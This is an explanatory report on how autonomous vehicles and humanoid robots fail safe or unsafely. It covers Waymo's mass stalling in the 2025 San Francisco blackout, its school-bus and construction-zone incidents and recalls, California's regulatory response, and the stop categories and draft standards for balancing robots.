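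## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: many robots stopping at once

Driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo caused trouble in San Francisco in December 2025 by waiting, unlike the Cruise car that injured a woman there by moving when it should have waited. Fortune reported that a substation fire on 20 December cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of them, some with their hazard lights blinking. Five crowded the junction outside one resident's apartment.

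### The afternoon of 20 December

Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. The table combines the two filings.

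| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals begin to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
| 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests from the cars for remote assistance rise far above the usual number |
| 5.28 pm | City staff first call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
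| 5.43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car that is blocking a street near a working fire |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car needed outside help to continue. Waymo points out that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving off by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which confuses stops with cars.

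An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. Dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

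The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it often cannot separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

### Waiting for confirmation

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to go. The cars could usually apply this rule without help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

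Sometimes, however, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks early in its service and says they worked well in smaller outages. They are sensible for a single car, because a signal that looks dark may be a red light that the cameras are not detecting properly, and running a red light is much worse than waiting half a minute.

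During the blackout, a single fault knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city, so many cars sent the same request for remote assistance at once. Waymo has not published how many requests they sent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

### A queue with invented numbers

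The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 400 cars in a city and has ten remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request for help, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving, so about four requests arrive each minute and the staff answer almost immediately. If the cars ran into difficulty independently, more than 20 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once in a thousand years, so ten staff would seem to be plenty.

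Then the power fails, and each car requests help once every ten minutes of driving. The 400 cars together send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute at first, then more slowly because waiting cars send no new requests. After ten minutes, about 126 cars are standing still. The queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still driving, since they send 20 requests a minute. The other 200 are stopped, and each waits ten minutes for help.

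In general, staff who give μ answers a minute can keep at most μ·T cars moving, where T is the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. Here, with 20 answers a minute and 10 minutes between requests, the limit is 20 × 10 = 200 cars, regardless of fleet size.

| Cars in the fleet | Still driving | Waiting | Length of each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 95 | about 5 | about half a minute |
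| 400 | 200 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |

If the company doubles its fleet from 400 to 800 without hiring more staff, every additional car will have to wait. A trial with 100 cars would not have revealed this problem, even in a blackout. The fallback meets the first three of the four conditions for keeping a robot safe but fails the last, because waiting is no longer acceptable when hundreds of cars do it for a long time.

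Suspending the service doesn't immediately empty the queue either, because the cars still have to return to their depots or find somewhere to park, and they encounter more dark signals on the way. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The example also leaves out the traffic jams that waiting cars cause, which delay other cars and the retrieval crews.

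### Software, management or the whole fleet

Waymo blamed the scale of the outage for the stoppages, along with a precaution that no longer suited the size of its fleet. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals "more decisively". By the end of January, it could mark a whole region as blacked out and had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

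In the example, this remedy increases T. If each car asked only once every 40 minutes, the 400 cars would send ten requests a minute, and the queue would disappear. One decision about a region replaces hundreds of answers about single junctions, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region. Some signals there may still have power, and police officers may be directing traffic by hand at other junctions, as they did on 20 December.

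Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they began to have problems. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend it after the requests surged. In the invented example, more than a third of the fleet stops within a quarter of that time.

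Waymo told the CPUC that the circumstances had presented a "novel challenge", but the trouble with Waymo's hotline does not appear to have been new. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025 and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

Before Waymo had explained the stoppage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, which was plausible because the outage also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. They might have rejected advice from remote staff. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests, which could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's later account confirms the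 overload but does not reveal how well the company managed the queue.

Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which he thinks is difficult if the company treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a system. If two cars are waiting nose to tail, answering the rear car's request achieves nothing until the front car moves, and by then the junction may look different. A request from a car in front of an ambulance should also take priority over an earlier request from a car on an empty side street. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, which may help.

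Smith also objects to counting a stop as a minimal risk condition just because the car had no better option. For four years he has asked for a "floor", a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, engineers should arguably classify it as still depending on a human to take over.

These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Waymo's update addresses one type of request that many cars may send at once. Suspending service earlier and managing the queue better would also help with requests nobody has anticipated, so these remedies matter more for a robot in an unstructured environment.

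### What California required

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes rules that the state's motor vehicle department adopted in April 2026. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an emergency zone to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The department can also limit the size of a fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. The department had published a first draft in August 2024, before the blackout, so the rules were not simply a reaction to it.

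The 30-second limit on answering calls from emergency officials, in force since July 2026, would have spared the dispatchers their long waits on the phone. It doesn't cover requests from the cars, so a company could comply by hiring people to answer the phone while its cars still waited at dark signals.

Companies must also report each "immobilization", including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars from the same manufacturer stopped at once. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and drives on when remote staff answer does not count. If the events of 20 December happened again, Waymo would have to report at most about 64 of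 its 1,593 long stops under this rule.

The CPUC collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly reports, so the city cannot see where the cars stopped or for how long. San Francisco asked the CPUC to open up these data. It also wanted every company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and test it with them in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Waymo had written in its own filing, two weeks before the city's, that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the CPUC's rulemaking needed to address. The proposed *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) covered exemptions, permits, airports and new types of vehicle, but not emergency plans, and left the proceeding open.

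Outsiders still cannot work out whether a company has enough remote staff. They would need to know how many cars are driving, how often they request help, and how many requests the staff can handle. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to operating cars or to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

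### Fireworks, floods and earthquakes

No blackout of similar size appears to have tested Waymo's update by early December 2026, but other events have stopped several of its cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power while idling, and *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that they blocked traffic for hours. Better information about dark signals would not have helped these cars, because a car with an empty battery cannot move aside even when told to.

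On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), and it paused the service at about 11 am. By then, several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When more storms approached five days later, Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 am, before they arrived. The mayor thanked the company (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

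This is close to what Koopman recommended, and it is a fallback for the whole fleet rather than for each car. It works because forecasters warn of storms in advance. An earthquake would strike without warning, while cars were on the road with passengers inside, and it might cut off the mobile networks along with the power. If it did, remote staff could not answer the cars, and any car that needed an answer would have to find a safe place to stop on its own or stay where it was.

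## School buses and closed freeways, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's cars waited too long in the San Francisco blackout, but in two other series of incidents they passed school buses that were letting children on or off and entered freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Drivers may normally use an open lane at the speed limit, but each time someone at the scene had suspended that rule, whether a bus driver putting out a stop sign, a crew setting out cones or a police officer starting to slow the traffic.

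Two federal agencies look into such incidents. NHTSA investigates safety defects and oversees recalls, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of individual incidents and recommends changes.

### A duty to wait and a duty to clear the way

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a bus that was showing both. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

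NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

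Earlier versions of the software had this feature without such trouble. On 20 August, Waymo released a version with a different method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Cars with the new version began to treat themselves as obstructions when they were only waiting. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing more buses. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that waiting for a school bus took precedence over clearing the way. It filed the recall on 10 December, when it knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

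The filing dates the first known case to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. But it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph before driving on, whereas the Atlanta car had stopped, so these may have been two different cars.

Both duties are sensible, and Dutch traffic law settles many conflicts of this sort by ranking the rules. Here the duties hardly conflicted, because a bus with its stop arm out is staying where it is, and a car that waits for it doesn't delay it. The conflict arose from the faulty prediction, and the wrong ranking then put the duty not to delay the bus ahead of the children's safety.

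### Austin, 12 January 2026

The Austin Independent School District documented 19 incidents in which Waymo's cars illegally passed its buses. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district said one car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they could obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to.

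Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company had decided on a recall because high safety standards included recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better. Every car already had the update by then. But school officials pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November (The Washington Times, 2025).

The best-documented incident came in the new year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video evidence. At about 7.55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane for eastbound traffic and no barrier down the middle. Then:

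1. The bus displayed strobing red lights and extended its two stop arms.
2. An empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three vehicles travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
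6. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

NTSB does not give the exact order of steps 3 and 4. Six vehicles passed the bus, so five other drivers broke the same law as the Waymo car. Four of them did so before the Waymo car moved. Nobody crashed. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for students with special needs. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of either incident.

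### When the person is wrong

The car's fallback was working up to the sixth step. The car had stopped and flagged its uncertainty, and it could have waited safely until the bus left. Remote assistance is supposed to help when a car's own software cannot resolve a question, but on East Oltorf Street the agent's answer led the car to stop waiting and commit a violation.

The agent mistakenly thought the school bus's signals were inactive, so better rules about school buses would not have helped. Anyone standing on the pavement could have seen that the signals were active. It is not known why the agent, who was watching through the car's cameras, got this wrong. The view may have been poor, or the passing traffic may have made the bus look as if it had finished loading.

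NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this kind of decision in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025. The agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote staff around stopped school buses and the criteria the car or the staff use to decide that the car may proceed.

If the agent wrongly answers "No", the car may hit a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait for a bus that isn't loading and annoys some drivers behind it. Yet one reply was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "No". Suppose, for illustration, that an agent wrongly answers "No" to one question in 200. If two agents made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong once in 40,000 questions. They would both be wrong more often than that, because they would be looking at the same pictures, and a bad camera angle that misled one would often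 mislead the other. Second opinions would also take more staff time, which ran short in the blackout.

The car could instead keep checking for the stop arm and stay stopped while it detected one, whatever the agent answered. This would protect against a careless answer, but if the software mistook another sign for a stop arm, nobody could release the car remotely and somebody would have to drive out to retrieve it. That is probably a good trade for school buses, since a wrongly stranded car is a nuisance, while one that wrongly passes a bus could hit a child.

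When the law is clear and the people nearby are breaking it, as the five human drivers were on East Oltorf Street, a robotaxi should follow the law. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that people handle odd situations by reading each other's behaviour, which robotaxis are often said to lack the ability to do. That is often true of people, but a car that copied those five drivers would have passed the bus without asking anyone.

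### Incidents after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the corrected software. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

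The fix could have helped even if most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty version had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the cars passed 20 stopped school buses in those nine weeks and 21 in the sixteen weeks that followed. Most incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 1.3. Judging the fix also requires knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus and waited. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the number of such encounters.

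Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. Schools close for the summer, so "since March" includes many weeks with few buses to pass. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket.

Still, a successful fix should have reduced incidents of the old kind to roughly zero. If the cars kept passing buses, either the fix was incomplete or the later incidents had other causes. At least one did have another cause. On 12 January, the car moved because an agent told it that the signals were off, not to clear the way for anybody, and a recall that reorders two software rules cannot fix that problem.

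### Into the construction zone

Waymo's cars had been driving on California freeways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first incidents that led to a recall happened in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a couple whose car sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

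In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to cars that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. Better perception would help a car that doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure, but not one that recognises the closure and crosses the cones to avoid something else. That car needs to rank hazards differently. Waymo did not name the other hazards, so outsiders cannot tell how reasonable the cars' choice was.

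Waymo addressed both faults. It improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, ranked the zones higher among freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect they may be in one. It also changed its procedures so remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a closure. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 driverless cars had the new software.

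Slowing down when in doubt is a sensible precaution around workers on foot, but it is less obviously safe on a freeway, where a car that brakes for a nonexistent closure may be hit from behind by a driver doing 65 mph. On a city street, the cautious action is usually safe whichever interpretation of the situation is correct, but at freeway speed, the right action under either interpretation may be dangerous if the other is correct.

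The thirteen entries happened on three days. Because the cars share their software, if one enters a closure by mistake, the next is likely to do the same. This makes the count harder to interpret, since seven entries on one day may be one mistake repeated seven times. A simple defence could be to route the rest of the fleet away from a closure as soon as one car enters it.

### The traffic break and the freeway ban

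Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Waymo sent out an update on 6 November to make such encounters less likely. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that a construction crew had marked off with cones.

These were probably the same three cars that the California DMV described as entering an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, places that incident one day before another on Interstate 280, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, which opens a gap ahead for officers to clear debris or reach a crash. A Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police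 blocked its way.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the US 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo has to provide sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service (TechSpot, *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*). Waymo can still test with a trained specialist in the car, and told Newsweek that it would (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

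Waymo also suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company emphasised that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, covered 4,488 cars and had no remedy yet. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November.

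### Defects, mistakes and gaps

| Incident | What went wrong | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A faulty prediction set off a wrongly ranked rule | Ordinary defect |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January | A remote agent gave a wrong answer | Human mistake |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | The cars did not recognise the closures | Ordinary defect |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May | The cars did not recognise the closure, ranked other hazards above it, or both | Ordinary defect |
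| Traffic break on Interstate 280 | The car did not treat the patrol car's weaving as an order to stay behind | Probably a gap in the rules |
| Officer out of sight | The car did not act safely once it could no longer see the officer | Partly a gap in the rules |

The classification is this report's own. The last two rows are the least certain because little is publicly known about how the software handled either situation.

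For the school buses and the construction zones, both the rule and its application were clear. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and to remain stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. A lane behind a row of cones is closed. Such rules can still be vague in some cases. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked about cars that pass a bus "exhibiting behavior indicative of preparation to load or unload passengers", and people could disagree about when preparation begins. A sharper definition would remove that vagueness, but the documented incidents were far from borderline.

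The traffic break is closer to open texture. No sign closes the road, and the usual rules on lanes and speed limits don't cover a weaving patrol car. Hogan recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Staying behind was acceptable whether the officer was closing the road, chasing somebody or dodging debris, so a driver didn't need to know which. The Waymo car could have taken the same safe action but did not.

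Yet this gap was of Hart's kind rather than Waismann's, because California's police often use traffic breaks and Waymo could have written a rule in advance against overtaking a patrol car sweeping across the lanes.

If an officer signals a driver to stop and then disappears behind a lorry, the driver has to judge how long the order lasts. The driver should plainly stay put for the next few seconds, but if the lorry moves away ten minutes later and the officer has left, waiting any longer would be absurd. The order expires somewhere in between, and hardly any rule specifies when. Designers can choose a time limit, but they also have to decide what the car should do when a second person, who may or may not be an officer, waves it on.

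These incidents support the practical worry that a company can miss some of the many foreseeable special situations, even after years of driving. Construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that a service that cannot reliably detect them was not ready for the freeway. The incidents give only weak support to the claim that language itself defeats the designers of robots, because none of them involved anything like Waismann's giant cat.

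### Repairing one gap at a time

A recall of this kind is mostly paperwork. Waymo owns the cars, so it has no other owners to notify, and it can correct thousands of cars with a software update. In the school bus case, it finished the repair more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Waymo can teach its whole fleet in days not to overtake in a traffic break, which human drivers must each learn separately. Hogan expects the remaining problems to be solved this way, "recall by recall". Waymo's spokesperson described the November filings as standard steps in refining the technology as the company moves into more complex driving environments.

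Waymo's updates have had mixed results so far and have not eliminated the problems they were meant to fix. The company updated its cars for school buses in November 2025, but incidents continued. It updated them for construction zones in June 2026, but eight more incidents in closed lanes followed in the autumn. The next incident after the update of 6 November came three days later. Nobody outside the company can work out whether the incident rate fell without figures for how many closures the cars handled correctly.

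One reason is that engineers base a repair on incidents that have already happened. They can reproduce the cone layout of 18 May in simulation and confirm that the new software stays out of the closed lane. But the next crew may space its cones differently, park a truck across the gap or close the lane from the other side. These are all closed freeway lanes, but a test on one arrangement shows little about how the software will handle the others.

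Any software update might also undo an earlier repair. The school bus defect appeared when Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users, which seemed unrelated to the rule about priority vehicles. Waymo can check that earlier repairs still work by re-running every past incident on each new version, and the set of tests grows with each recall. These tests protect only against old failures that recur in the same form.

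The December and June remedies both moved one duty above another. If a car has n duties and any two can conflict, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 190 for 20 duties and 1,225 for 50. A single ranked list settles all of them, but some of its answers will be wrong. If Waymo ranked staying out of closed lanes above everything else, a car that came upon a pile-up would crash into it rather than swerve through the cones into an empty lane. Waymo wrote that the new software ranks construction zones "more appropriately", which suggests that it left room for such exceptions, but each exception is another place where the software can choose wrongly.

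A more dependable remedy is to keep the cars out of places where they get into trouble. A car that never uses the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if the crew has arranged the cones in a way nobody thought to test. The Austin school district similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at certain hours. The software update did not prevent the violation on East Oltorf Street at 7.55 on a school morning, but the district's proposal might have.

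Restricting the operating domain, as Simon Burton recommended, only postpones the problem if the cars return too early, so it matters who decides when they are ready. In June, Waymo restored freeway driving after its own review. The closed-lane incidents it reported in November began more than three months later, so a summer without such incidents would not have been enough to show that the repair had worked. This time Waymo must also satisfy the DMV, which has not said publicly how much evidence is sufficient. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy, and by early December there was no sign that California had lifted the ban.

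## Robots that cannot simply stop: walking machines and vehicles under ice

A robot lawnmower can stop safely much more easily than a robotaxi on a freeway. Morrison (2021), in *3 tips to developing outdoor robots for unstructured environments*, explained that the commercial mowers of Scythe Robotics, the company Morrison runs, can brake and stop their blades if there is any doubt that they can work safely. A mower standing on a lawn with its blades still obstructs nobody. It doesn't need to identify what caused the doubt, and a false alarm wastes only a little mowing time. Scythe could therefore set cautious limits and put its machines to work early, "without waiting for perfection".

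Unlike the mower on its lawn, a walking robot may fall over when it loses power, and a vehicle under an ice shelf is not in a good place to wait.

### Three ways to stop

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens to the power | Robot arm bolted to the floor | Two-legged robot |
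|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | The brakes clamp and the arm stays put | It may fall |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | The arm slows down, then the brakes clamp | It has time to crouch or sit first |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and the power stays on | The arm holds its position | It stands still and keeps balancing |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. A two-legged robot stays upright by correcting its balance many times a second, which it cannot do without power. If its joints go limp, it slumps. If brakes lock them, its body stays rigid but may still topple because its feet are small.

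*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the final report of an IEEE study group, notes that locked joints with the power off are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but that for a humanoid "it must be assumed that a locked pose is unstable".

The average humanoid in the group's survey of more than 160 models is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. The simplest way to estimate the energy of its fall is to treat it as a uniform rod that pivots about its feet. Its centre of mass then drops from half its height to the floor, which releases

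E = m·g·h/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 1.63 / 2 ≈ 530 J

The falling robot has as much energy as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from nearly 8 m, and its head hits the floor at √(3gh), about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). A fall that starts from a lean of five degrees lasts about 1.2 seconds. These figures are rough because a real humanoid bends at the knees and loses some energy in its joints. An alert adult might step aside in that time, but a toddler or somebody lying in bed could not. Nearly all the models in the survey have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

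### Crouching, standing and keeping people away

The obvious fallback is a category 1 stop in which the robot crouches or sits down before the power goes off. Halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy of a fall, and a robot sitting on the floor has little distance left to fall. But sitting down takes a second or two of working motors, joint sensors and balance software, and one of these may already have failed. It also takes space, which the robot may not have on a staircase or with a child behind it. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. A humanoid may create a new hazard by throwing out an arm to keep its balance on the way down.

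A robot in working order can instead stand still with its motors on, which is called a category 2 stop. This is the natural fallback when it is unclear what the robot should do. For example, a humanoid that comes to police tape across the pavement can plant both feet and wait, but only until its battery runs out or someone knocks it over.

Balance also fits badly into the usual practice of rating safety functions by how rarely they fail. Performance level d, which industrial robots typically need for their most important safety functions, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a humanoid in a busy warehouse gets ten bumps an hour and recovers from 99.9% of them. It will fall about once every 100 hours, even with every component working as designed. Not every fall hurts somebody, but this is 10,000 times the rate level d allows for dangerous failures. Prather and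 Keller therefore want engineers to measure how often a robot keeps its balance in given conditions. They also recommend the kind of analysis carmakers do under ISO 21448 for harm that occurs without a malfunction.

Another option is to keep people at a distance. Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for the robot's motion. When somebody enters the zone, the robot stops stepping and keeps both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from that person if the power failed. They offer this as an illustration, not as a recommended rule.

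For the average model, the zone covers about 8 m², so nobody could get past the robot in an ordinary corridor without entering it. If people enter from both sides, the robot has no safe direction to fall. The zone also rules out some tasks people want humanoids to do, such as helping an elderly person out of bed. Halfway through that lift, the robot can't let go or back away, and if it freezes, the person is left hanging in its arms. It should probably finish the lift or lower the person back onto the bed, and either means working for several more seconds after something has gone wrong.

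Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. Padding needs no software or power at the moment of failure, so it comes closest to the semaphore arm that drops by its own weight. It reduces the force of an impact but does little for someone trapped under a 66 kg robot.

### A draft standard for factories

No finished international safety standard deals with these questions yet. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed one, it noted that companies were already using machines that have to balance, but that its standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address the hazards of these machines. The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include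 robots that balance on two legs, four legs or wheels.

Drafting of the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company that is taking part in the work. By June 2026 ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for comment, and further rounds of voting remain. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version that it dates from January 2026. Publication before 2028 would be ahead of schedule.

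The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It does not cover household, medical or underwater robots, or hazards from use in nuclear environments. ISO plans a second part on how companies should integrate the robots into their operations. Starting with factories is sensible, because a factory can train its workers, mark a zone on the floor and install a gantry. But the draft will not help with the nursing homes that Weng and colleagues had in mind in 2009.

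The IEEE study group also considered homes and hospitals. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, by the group's leader, Prather, presents the group's report as a roadmap for future standards, not a standard itself. The group found that no published standard measures how well a humanoid keeps its balance. It proposed tests in which people push the robot while it stands, give it loads to carry, and make it fall to measure how hard it lands and whether it ends in a safe position. Standards could then set pass marks for different workplaces.

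Prather and Keller concede that the possible combinations of tasks far outnumber the tests anyone could write. They add that nobody has proved that a robot that does well in such tests will do well in a real workplace. A humanoid could pass every pushing test on a clean floor and still fall when somebody leans on it on a wet floor.

### When floating up is no longer safe

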